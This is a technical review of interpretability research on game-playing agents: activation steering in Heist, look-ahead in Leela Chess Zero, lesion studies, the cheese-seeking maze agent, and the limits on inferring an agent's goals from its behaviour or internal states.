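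Trying many offsets and reporting the best one exaggerates the success rate. If the true rate is 40% at each of 20 offsets and the experimenter runs 50 trials at each, the standard error is about 7 points, and the best of the 20 will show about 53% on average. Measuring the chosen offset again on new mazes removes this bias. This bias can't explain the switch to green, because the unedited agent collected green first in at most 7% of runs.

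### Probes and sparse autoencoders

One set of linear probes on the same network predicted which object the agent was currently after, and the other predicted which direction it should move in.

| Layer | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

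The student concludes that the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) turn it into a direction. The first claim is plausible, although a probe on the screen might identify the target nearly as well. The evidence for the second is weak, because direction accuracy was already 63.6% in conv3a and only 3.7 points higher in fc2.

The low scores at both ends of the table are hard to interpret. In conv1a, five individual channels identified blue keys with more than 90% accuracy, five did so for red keys and three for the gem. A probe on the whole layer can use all of these channels, so its score of 20.0% probably reflects a problem with the probe. If the agent's moves depend on fc3, that layer must also contain information about direction. Conv1a was the best layer for steering towards the gem, which also suggests that an early layer can matter despite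 a poor probe score.

The student then tested whether the shared channels contained separate features for each object. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It can sometimes separate signals that share a channel. The student trained five autoencoders on each of two layers, with four times as many features as channels. When run on the reconstructions, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for conv4a and 102% for conv3a. But the features, like the channels, responded to several objects at different levels.

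This makes a hidden set of object-specific features less likely, although the autoencoder might have missed them. The probes can't settle the question, because a linear probe could read all four objects from one graded signal. If the signal $x$ is near 0, 1, 2 or 3 depending on the object, the scores

$$l_k = kx - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, 3$$

are linear in $x$, and the highest always belongs to the number nearest to $x$. The 99.3% accuracy is therefore compatible with either arrangement.

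These findings come from one game and one small network, and mostly from a single checkpoint. The pattern of negative regions appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels changed. Many of the edits also set activations far outside the range the network normally produces. When the student set one location in one channel to various values, different ranges attracted the agent to different objects, but most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

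### Internal states that never occur in play

An edit outside the normal range can change behaviour through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Suppose an activation $h$ stays between 0 and 3 in ordinary play, and a later unit adds $2\max(0, h - 10)$ to the logit for "left". This term is zero in ordinary play. A researcher who raises $h$ from 3 to 11 adds 2 to the logit, and at a fork with even odds the probability of going left rises from 50% to 88%. Random vectors of the same length would hardly change $h$, so they would have no effect. The experiment would seem to confirm that $h$ makes the agent go left, although $h$ never influences a move in ordinary play.

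Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such cases "pernicious". They also describe harmless cases, where the edit moves the state outside its normal range only in directions that later layers ignore. Whether an edit is harmless depends on the claim being tested, since an unusual state may leave the final output unchanged but still mislead someone about the layers in between. They tested steering by average differences, reconstruction by sparse autoencoders and a more elaborate kind of patching, and all three produced unusual internal states.

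An edited state can be unnatural even when each activation stays within its own normal range. In one of their proofs, the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$. Each coordinate is within its normal range, but the new point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. The Heist student considers the clamping results the stronger evidence because zero is a normal value for the activations. That is a fair reason to prefer them to the extreme edits, but setting many channels to zero at once could still produce an unusual combination.

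One response is to steer along the natural states. If they form a ring, a straight line from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ passes through $(0.5, 0.5)$, well inside the ring, where no natural state lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) follows the curve instead. Grant and colleagues add a penalty when searching for an intervention, to keep edited states closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate, though they call it only an initial step.

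Even a perfectly natural edit shows only that the agent can choose its target in this way. The network may normally use another route, which the edit overrides. A researcher can check this in unedited runs, where the Heist agent collected something other than the blue key first about 7% of the time. If higher activations in conv4a normally make the agent choose the green key, they should already be higher at the start of runs where it chose green than in runs in similar mazes where it chose blue. The researcher could then patch ordinary activations into the runs where it chose green and see whether it chooses blue instead.

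### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search to test whether the network itself looks ahead. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it has a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares. At the output, a move's score depends only on the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves in the internal states of the squares those moves involve.

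To test whether a chess network looks ahead, researchers used 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a much weaker network didn't. They focused on the first three moves of each solution: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. If the network looks ahead, patching its activations at the square where the third move lands should make it less likely to find the first move.

The patches came from a slightly different board, for instance with one pawn missing. If the two boards had differed in obvious ways, patching would have changed many things unrelated to look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated hundreds of small changes to each puzzle's board and chose one that spoiled the best move for Leela but hardly affected the weaker network's choice.

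They measured the effect in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, leaving out the first move's landing square and the one they had changed. This averaged only 0.55, even though taking the largest of 61 effects biases the figure upwards.

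They then looked for how this information reaches the first move. Transformers move information between squares through attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every pair of squares. One head, L12H12, often gave a large weight to the pair linking the third move's landing square to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million of these weights, and setting just this one to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

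Another experiment used heads that follow the moves of particular pieces. If the third move was a rook move, for example, Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving its landing square through the "rook heads". Blocking the heads for the right piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces, or the right heads on a random square, made little difference. This control is much better than a random vector because the edits are similar. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

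The evidence covers only certain positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The effects were much weaker in the other 17%.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching head L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73 where the first two moves landed on the same square and the third on another, but no single head mattered much where all three squares differed. In some groups, the fifth and even the seventh move also affected the network's choice. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines of play. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as we would expect if it considers the consequences of both. Cruz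 says the experiments can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Plans that the network overrides

A plan can influence the output without deciding the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found the move that Leela's network would have made after each layer by switching off the contributions of later layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after an intermediate layer but not after the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

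The look-ahead experiments gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In 97.0% of cases, the network's own forecast of the game was better for the correct move than for the move it chose. The correct line included a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, whereas the network usually chose a quiet move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. To test this, they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. They chose the layer and strength on a general set of puzzles, and these settings recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which they had kept separate. When they instead chose the strength on half of the general set and tested it on the other half, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger increase than with 50 random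 vectors.

This is good evidence that the network misses solutions because it plays cautiously, but weaker evidence that the steering restores a plan it had already made. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bolder play will improve results on puzzles that reward sacrifices, whether or not there was an earlier plan to restore. The added vector was also half as long as the layer's average activation vector, so it may have produced unusual internal states.

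The forgotten puzzles still matter for claims about goals. Even if a probe finds a route to the gem in the agent's internal state, and patching that route changes the agent's action probabilities, the agent might still go somewhere else.

### When an edit changes nothing

Edits that don't change the agent's behaviour are just as easy to misread. Suppose two channels both store the gem's position, and the agent can find the gem with either one. Clamping either channel alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to an orchestra, where the other string players cover for one who is missing, but removing the whole section would be obvious.

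Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, silenced neurons and cut connections in a tiny network that played Space Invaders. The intact network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Silencing neuron 0 barely affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Evidently, a neuron that sends the wrong signal can harm play more than a silent one.

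They then silenced neurons in many combinations and calculated each one's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's result fairly among its members. It is the average difference that neuron $i$ makes when the experimenter adds the $N$ neurons back one by one, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of neurons that come before $i$ in the order and $v$ is the score. If either of the two gem channels alone is enough to score 10 points, the first to return adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5. Silencing them one at a time gives 0 for both, because the other channel is still enough. The number of combinations doubles with every added neuron, so Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orders instead of every possible order. In the Space Invaders network, neuron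 0 had the highest Shapley value.

Copies in other layers may also explain why patching a single layer never changed the language model's move in Arghal and colleagues' experiments. A researcher can check for copies by patching more and more places until the behaviour changes. An edit might also fail because it is too weak or points in the wrong direction. This could explain why the probes' vectors failed to redirect the Craftax agent even though editing its weights worked.

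A failed edit is more informative if it blocks every route from the screen to the action. It is also more informative if the same kind of edit works for something the agent certainly uses, such as the positions of the walls.

### Breaking the chip that runs the game

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 6502, an early computer processor nearly identical to the 6507 that ran Atari games, and had it start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then forced each of its 3,510 transistors on, one at a time, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

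Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting. Disabling any of another 200 stopped two games, and disabling any of a further 186 stopped just one. The rest made no difference. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and each of the 186 happened to perform one that only one of the games needed while starting up. The same transistor could easily matter for a fourth game. Jonas and Kording therefore say it would be "grossly misleading" to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors".

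The intervention was precise and the simulation had no noise, so better data wouldn't have helped. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, describes a similar failure. In it, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers hit with a hammer and finds that those with display problems all have damaged video cards, but still doesn't know how a computer works.

Plots of the chip's activity were little more informative. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in producing it. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, some of these matched the processor's clock and whether it was reading or writing memory. The matches were real but explained little about how the chip computes. Lesioning parts in combination, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did, can find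 transistors that back each other up, but a Shapley value measures only how much a part contributes.

Jonas and Kording think a better theory would have been the most obvious help, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. They would also have learned more by controlling which instructions the microprocessor they studied was running. Researchers can use both approaches with game-playing agents. They can build a maze that isolates one decision, then use a hypothesis about how the network makes that decision to choose which activations to change.

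The experiment on Leela's rook heads is a good test because the hypothesis predicted which heads would matter in which puzzle. The +4.8 offset in Heist is weaker evidence. It reliably sends the agent to the green key, but nobody could have predicted the number, and it would probably be different in another network. A stronger test would be to measure how much conv4a's activations rise after the agent collects the blue key, use that as the offset in new mazes, and see whether the agent goes to the green key.

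## Deciding whether an agent has one goal or several

An agent that heads for one object in some mazes and a different object in others may have two goals, or a single goal that makes different targets sensible in different places. Mini and colleagues argue that their maze agent, a mouse that usually looks for cheese but sometimes heads for a corner, has several goals. Other researchers have questioned parts of their argument.

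### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to find cheese in mazes. For network $n$, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right $n$ by $n$ squares during training. Reaching it earned 10 points and ended the episode. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with $n = 5$ and tested it with cheese anywhere in the maze. The agent started in the bottom left. In many mazes it reached the cheese, in others it ignored the cheese and went towards the top-right corner, and in a few it reached neither.

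The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner start out together and split at the decision square. If the cheese is on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the agent's route can't show which of the two it is heading for. Mini and colleagues started with 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239.

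They then tried to predict the outcome from features of the maze with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3)}}$$

With three distances as features, the predictions were right for 82.4% of held-out mazes.

| Distance | Weight | Accuracy with this distance alone | Accuracy with only the other two |
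|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | −1.405 | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 76.1% | 81.7% |

All three weights are negative, so the agent is less likely to reach cheese farther from the corner or from the decision square. The corner can have a strong effect. In one maze from Mini and colleagues' original forum post, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

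Surprisingly, the straight-line distance to the cheese also affects whether the agent pursues it. The agent has to walk through the corridors, so if it were maximising discounted reward, only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it, even when the walk is long.

The number of steps might appear to matter only because the agent's moves are partly random, which gives it more chances to go astray on a longer route. To check this, Mini and colleagues compared the agent's action probabilities in two mazes with the same straight-line distances but walks of different lengths to the cheese. The agent was far less likely to turn towards the cheese when the walk was longer, so the number of steps does seem to affect its choice.

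### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues judged that 11 channels track the cheese. One of these, channel 55, has positive activations where the cheese is and negative activations elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive activations moved with it.

To test all 11 channels together, their activations were replaced with those from another maze. The agent's most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mostly through the location of the cheese, although the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

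A second comparison, in 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. Replacing the 11 cheese channels changed the action probabilities, averaged over every open square, by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Only the cheese channels showed an effect of location, but Mini and colleagues had expected a larger one. The average includes many corridor squares where the agent has no real choice, which probably hides some of the effect. It would help to know how often replacing random channels changes the action at decision squares.

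They also set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at a place of their choosing, and the agent often went there. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to the chosen square:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

On 13 by 13 mazes, the probability of each move along the route to the target averaged 0.647 over all target squares with the edit to channel 55, and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. This doesn't mean that the agent arrives 65% or 70% of the time. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the route without making any other move only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time if the probability were 0.695. It could still arrive after pausing or turning back.

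Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the researchers concluded that their search had missed some cheese-tracking circuits. The edits also worked less well far from the route to the top-right corner. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers guessed that they would succeed about half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right.

### Two vectors that work in only one direction

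The "cheese vector" is the network's internal state with cheese in the maze minus its state without cheese, both recorded at the starting square. Mini and colleagues subtracted it at every step in 100 mazes, and the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect.

Turner made a second vector by taking the network's internal state for a maze with a passage opened to the extreme top-right corner and subtracting its state for the original maze. Adding this vector attracted the agent to the corner, including in some mazes where it would otherwise have stopped in a dead end nearby. Subtracting it did almost nothing. Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector together produced both effects. The cheese vector also worked on the other networks whose agents took detours to reach cheese, though less clearly on some.

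If the vectors changed how strongly each place attracts the agent, we would expect both adding and subtracting them to affect its behaviour. One author suggested instead that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese from the rest of the network. Adding it would then do nothing, because the network has already detected the cheese. Two observations support this. The vector works in other mazes only if their cheese is within about two squares of its position in the original maze, and subtracting the vector often makes the agent act exactly as if there were no cheese.

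A similar explanation might apply to the top-right vector. Since Turner made it by opening a passage, adding it may make the network respond as if such a passage were there. Where there is no passage, subtracting the vector would have no passage signal to remove. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the vector raises the priority of going to the corner. An experimenter could compare these explanations by adding the vector in mazes where the passage is already open. If the vector only signals a passage, it should have little effect there, but if it raises the corner's priority, it should still strengthen the network's tendency to go to the corner.

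### The case for several goals

Mini and colleagues designed the study around shard theory, the hypothesis that agents acquire several drives, or "shards", during training, each strongest in situations like those where it led to reward. In this agent, one shard would steer it towards cheese and others towards the top right, and the maze would determine which prevails.

Part of their argument comes from how the networks were trained. When the cheese was always in the corner square, going to the corner was enough, and the network trained that way never goes out of its way for cheese. When the cheese could be on any of 25 squares ($n = 5$), an agent that only went to the corner would often have missed it, so the network trained that way must also have learned to respond to the cheese. But if it had simply learned to fetch cheese, it would not leave so much of it behind in the test mazes. Neither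 goal alone explains its behaviour in both training and testing.

The influences on the agent can also be changed separately. Subtracting one vector suppresses cheese-seeking, adding another attracts the agent to the corner, and the two effects combine. Editing one cheese-tracking channel, 42, affects the agent's moves in a smaller part of the maze than editing another, 55. The researchers take this as a sign that each channel feeds a slightly different mechanism for pursuing cheese.

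"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" doesn't claim that the agent has exactly two goals. The researchers at first treated mazes where the agent went to neither the cheese nor the top-right corner as exceptions, but later decided that its goals are richer than reaching those two places.

### Is channel 55 a belief?

In the forum discussion, one commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. An author replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network attracts the agent to a target that moves with the cheese, which includes a channel that supplies the location. The commenter agreed that motivation must reduce to simple computations, but reserved "values" for parts that would give reliable control over a much more capable agent. Changing where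 such an agent thinks an object is would not reliably control what it does, because its plans could be complicated.

This dispute is partly about words, but it affects how to interpret the edits. An agent that avoided cheese would also need to represent where the cheese is, and its channel 55 could look the same. The attraction must come from how later layers use the channel, which Mini and colleagues say they don't yet understand in depth. The edit to channel 55 shows that the agent goes where the network registers cheese. An edit that made the agent indifferent to the cheese without changing the registered location would be stronger evidence of a separately stored goal.

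### Correlated distances

Another commenter warned that correlated features can make regression weights misleading, including whether they are positive or negative. The original post had included a fourth distance with an unexpected positive weight, which the authors now regard as a statistical artefact.

The usual measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor:

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

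where $R^2$ is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. Mini and colleagues treat values above 4 as a warning. In a regression with six distances, the two between the decision square and the cheese had values of 5.4 (in steps) and 5.2 (in a straight line). The value for the straight line from the cheese to the corner was 108, mainly because the regression included two nearly identical versions of it.

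The authors replied that the signs were stable. When they repeated the regression on 200 random subsets of the features, the weights on both the number of steps and the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese kept their signs. The evidence is stronger for the number of steps, which also had a negative weight in all 13 of the networks they compared. The weight on straight-line distance was negative in nine of those networks, zero in three and positive in one. Leaving straight-line distance out of the main regression reduces accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and the authors report that it failed to help in some regressions on a second batch of mazes.

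One of the authors, posting as monte m, plotted the agent's success against the cheese's position relative to the corner and noted that the relationship was non-linear. Logistic regression, however, assumes that every extra square changes the log odds by the same amount. If the real effect of steps is curved, a correlated feature such as the straight-line distance can improve the predictions without affecting the agent.

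The effect of straight-line distance on the agent's choices is the main statistical evidence against a single goal, because an agent with one discounted objective would be expected to make choices that depend on the number of steps. More direct evidence would come from comparing the action probabilities at the decision square in pairs of mazes that require the same number of steps but have different straight-line distances.

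### A second goal or a habit

The trips to the corner might also come from a habit the agent learned in training, such as going up and right. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Trim and Grayston (2024), tests the simplest version of this on a maze agent from the same family. In a maze without cheese, the agent went up with a probability of over 80%. In another maze, the way to the corner began with a step left, although the agent could also go up. It went left with a probability of 96%, so a general preference for going up can't explain its behaviour there.

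Trim and Grayston also considered whether the corner was a subgoal, a place the agent visits on its way to the cheese. They put the agent in the top-right corner and the cheese in the bottom left. The agent's most probable move was down, at about 51%, while moving left, towards the cheese, was under 10%. This is evidence against a subgoal, but each of these tests used a single maze.

A later experiment on the network from the maze study suggests a subtler habit. When the cheese was in the training region, one channel in the last convolutional layer was highly active mainly if the agent should go up to reach it. With the cheese elsewhere, the channel was often highly active when the route to the corner led up, and the agent took that route. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting this channel to zero raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to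 52%.

The same channel therefore helps the agent find cheese in familiar mazes and leads it away from cheese in unfamiliar ones. The network may have a single set of route-finding channels rather than separate mechanisms for cheese and the corner. If so, those channels indicated the right route throughout training but often indicate the wrong one in unfamiliar mazes.

Going to the corner can be a goal the agent pursues, since it gets there in mazes with very different layouts. But this doesn't imply that the network stores two goals. One commenter predicted that an agent trained on slightly more varied mazes would nearly always fetch the cheese. The researchers replied that even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 by 15 squares sometimes goes to the corner instead.

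### One objective that looks like two

Suppose a maze contains two objects, A worth 1 point and B worth 2. Taking either one ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. A reward-maximising agent that is $a$ steps from A and $b$ steps from B heads for A if

$$0.9^a > 2 \times 0.9^b, \quad\text{which means}\quad b - a > \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/0.9)} \approx 6.6$$

Suppose an agent with one objective goes for A whenever B is at least 7 steps farther away, and otherwise for B. Its plots could easily suggest two goals. If the network represents its target strongly enough, an embedding will show one cluster of states for A and another for B. If a door opens halfway through an episode, so that B is suddenly only 3 steps farther away than A instead of 12, the agent turns round and heads for B, and any activation that tracks the target switches at that moment. A logistic regression on $b - a$, the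 extra distance to B, would also predict the agent's choices almost perfectly.

Mini and colleagues treat the success of their regression as evidence of context-dependent goals. But the choices of this single-goal agent are even more predictable from the maze, so predictability alone can't show whether an agent has one goal or several.

The reward maximiser can be compared with two other agents. The first has two competing drives that weaken with distance. A pulls with strength $1/a$ and B with strength $2/b$, and the agent follows the stronger pull. The second has a fixed order, taking A if A is in the maze and B only if A is missing. The Heist agent behaved similarly when it fetched the blue key first even though it needed no keys.

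To separate them, an experimenter can make both walks longer by the same number of steps:

| Steps to A | Steps to B | Reward maximiser | Two drives | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | B | A | A |
| 13 | 18 | B | B | A |
| 3 | 11 | A | A | A |
| 13 | 21 | A | B | A |

The first two rows are enough to identify the agent with two drives. The extra ten steps multiply both discounted rewards by $0.9^{10}$, so the reward maximiser makes the same choice in both rows. For the agent with two drives, the pull of A falls from 0.33 to 0.08 while the pull of B falls only from 0.25 to 0.11, so its choice changes from A to B. The agent with a fixed order chooses A both times. Real agents choose with some randomness, so the experimenter should compare action probabilities over many mazes.

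The internal state can distinguish the agents even when they make the same moves. Suppose the agent starts 13 steps from A and 18 from B, and both routes share a corridor for the first ten steps, so all three agents walk down it in the same way. If a probe can decode the target, it should indicate B throughout the corridor for the reward maximiser and A throughout for the agent with a fixed order. For the agent with two drives, it should change from B to A when A is 5 steps away, although nothing in the maze has changed.

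Someone could also describe an agent with separate drives toward rewards A and B as having a single objective, where a reward is worth its points divided by the number of steps needed to reach it. Both descriptions predict the same choices between A and B. The two-drive description is more informative if each drive can be changed separately. An experimenter could test this by weakening the agent's response to A and checking whether it still approaches B in the same way in mazes that contain only B.

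### Many rewards, one policy

Working out a reward function from an agent's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with an agent that has nothing to gain. Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. The agent would make exactly the same choices between A and B if B were worth 3 points instead of 2 and the discount factor were 0.85 instead of 0.9, so we can't tell from these choices alone whether it cares more about B or is more patient.

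Potential-based shaping produces a whole family of such rewards. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each situation, and define a new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly all the added terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

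If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so the best policy stays the same.

In the key game with a discount factor of 0.99, let $\Phi$ be 1 while the agent has the key and 0 otherwise, including after the episode ends. Taking the key now earns 0.99 points, each step with the key costs 0.01, and taking the gem earns 9 points instead of 10. An agent that maximises this reward behaves exactly like one that cares only about the gem, although someone reading the reward function would probably say that the agent has a second goal, to get the key. Changing the maze wouldn't distinguish the two agents, because the $\Phi$ terms cancel in every layout.

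An accurate critic would distinguish the new reward from the original, because the new reward lowers the value of each situation by $\Phi(s)$. With the gem 40 steps from the key, the original value estimate rises from 6.62 just before the pickup to 6.69 just after it. With the new reward, it falls from 6.62 to 5.69, since the agent has already received the bonus. So a plot of the internal state can show a difference in the reward the critic learned to predict, even though that difference doesn't affect what the agent will do.

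### Goals, beliefs and abilities

So far, the agents have known the maze and chosen well. If we drop that assumption, there are many more possible explanations. When the mouse leaves the cheese and walks to the corner, it may be after the corner. It may also be after cheese and wrongly register it in the corner, or be after cheese and fail to find the route. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann expressed the problem as a decomposition:

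$$\pi = p(R)$$

We can describe an agent by a reward $R$, which is what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into a policy $\pi$. We observe only the policy. A planner that maximises $R$ produces the same behaviour as one that minimises $-R$, or one that ignores rewards and follows fixed rules. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as the sensible ones. We therefore have to make assumptions about the agent's competence to infer its goal.

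The evidence that the maze agent uses straight-line distance is consistent with either one goal or several. The agent might have a separate drive that visual closeness activates. Or it might have a single discounted objective but estimate the walking distance badly, using straight-line distance as a rough guide that may well have been good enough in the training mazes. Under either explanation, cheese that looks close would attract the agent more.

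A probe for the number of steps to the cheese could help distinguish a mistaken belief from a separate drive. If the probe's estimate is too low when the cheese looks close, and the agent's choices follow that estimate instead of the true distance, a mistaken belief is the better explanation. If the estimate is right but the agent is still drawn to cheese that looks close, the evidence favours a separate drive.

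### How much the internal state can settle

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how well an observer can predict an agent's choices in new situations. They assumed that the observer knows what the agent is maximising and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The observer does not know the agent's world model, which is its representation of how causes produce those effects.

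Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how often each one succeeds and how this relates to blood pressure. Then some patients start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a favourable level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything seen in training. In one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Two AIs, one with each model, would have behaved identically until now but would choose different treatments for the patients taking the added drug.

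The training data still narrow the possibilities a little. In this example, the AI could believe that the second treatment is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better. Since this range includes zero, the data don't rule out either choice.

Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact condition for ruling out a decision. In the simplest case, the outcome $Y$ is either success (1) or failure (0), and the decision doesn't affect whether some condition $z$ holds. If an experimenter then forces $z$ to hold, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ when some other decision $d$ satisfies

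$$P_d(z, Y=1) - P_{d^*}(z, Y=1) > 1 - P(z)$$

The left side is how much more often $d$ succeeded than $d^*$ with $z$ present, as a share of all cases. The right side is the share of cases without $z$. Suppose that with $z$ present $d$ succeeds 80% of the time and $d^*$ 50%. If $z$ held in 90% of cases, the left side is 0.27 and the right side 0.1, so the observer can rule out $d^*$. If $z$ held in only 40%, the left side is 0.12 and the right side 0.6, so the observer can't. Past behaviour reveals less about rarer conditions. Cheese outside the top-right region is an extreme case, because it never occurred in the mouse's training.

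These limits apply even when the observer knows the agent's goal, so someone who must also infer the goal is in a worse position. Bellot and colleagues think their results help justify work on designing and inferring agents' world models. Their limits apply only to inference from behavioural data alone, and evidence from inside a network can rule out some of the models that fit the behaviour.

In the maze study, the cheese-tracking channels follow the cheese outside the training region, so the network doesn't generally fail to detect it there. A more specific test would compare these channels in mazes where the agent takes the cheese and mazes where it doesn't, with the cheese at similar distances. If the activations are much weaker when the agent leaves the cheese, the network may be failing to detect it. If they are equally strong, the cause must be in another channel or a later layer.

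An agent's internal state may not separate beliefs from goals. Suppose how strongly an agent tends to move towards a corner depends on a single activation of 0.6. This could stand for a 60% chance of finding something worth 1 point or a 30% chance of finding something worth 2. If no other part of the network represents the probability or the value separately, further recordings can't show which interpretation is right, because the network stores only the product. An experimenter can still use the activation to predict what the agent will do, but would have no good reason to call it a belief or a desire.

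### Other explanations for two goals in a plot

Two clusters in an embedding, or a trace that switches between two levels, may have any of the following explanations, and several can be true at once. The checks are for a plot that seems to show one goal involving object A and another involving object B.

| Explanation | Why it looks like two goals | Check that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| One objective with two targets | The agent chooses whichever object is worth more after discounting | Lengthen both walks equally. A reward maximiser with a fixed discount factor should not change its choice. |
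| Two phases of play | The agent usually visits A early and B late | Start some episodes with B nearby and A far away. The states should group by target and not by time. |
| Subgoals | The agent needs A in order to get B | Remove the need for A, for instance by opening the door. The agent should still go for A. |
| Two kinds of screen | Mazes where it seeks A look different from mazes where it seeks B | Map the raw screens and the states of an untrained network. Neither should show the same two groups. |
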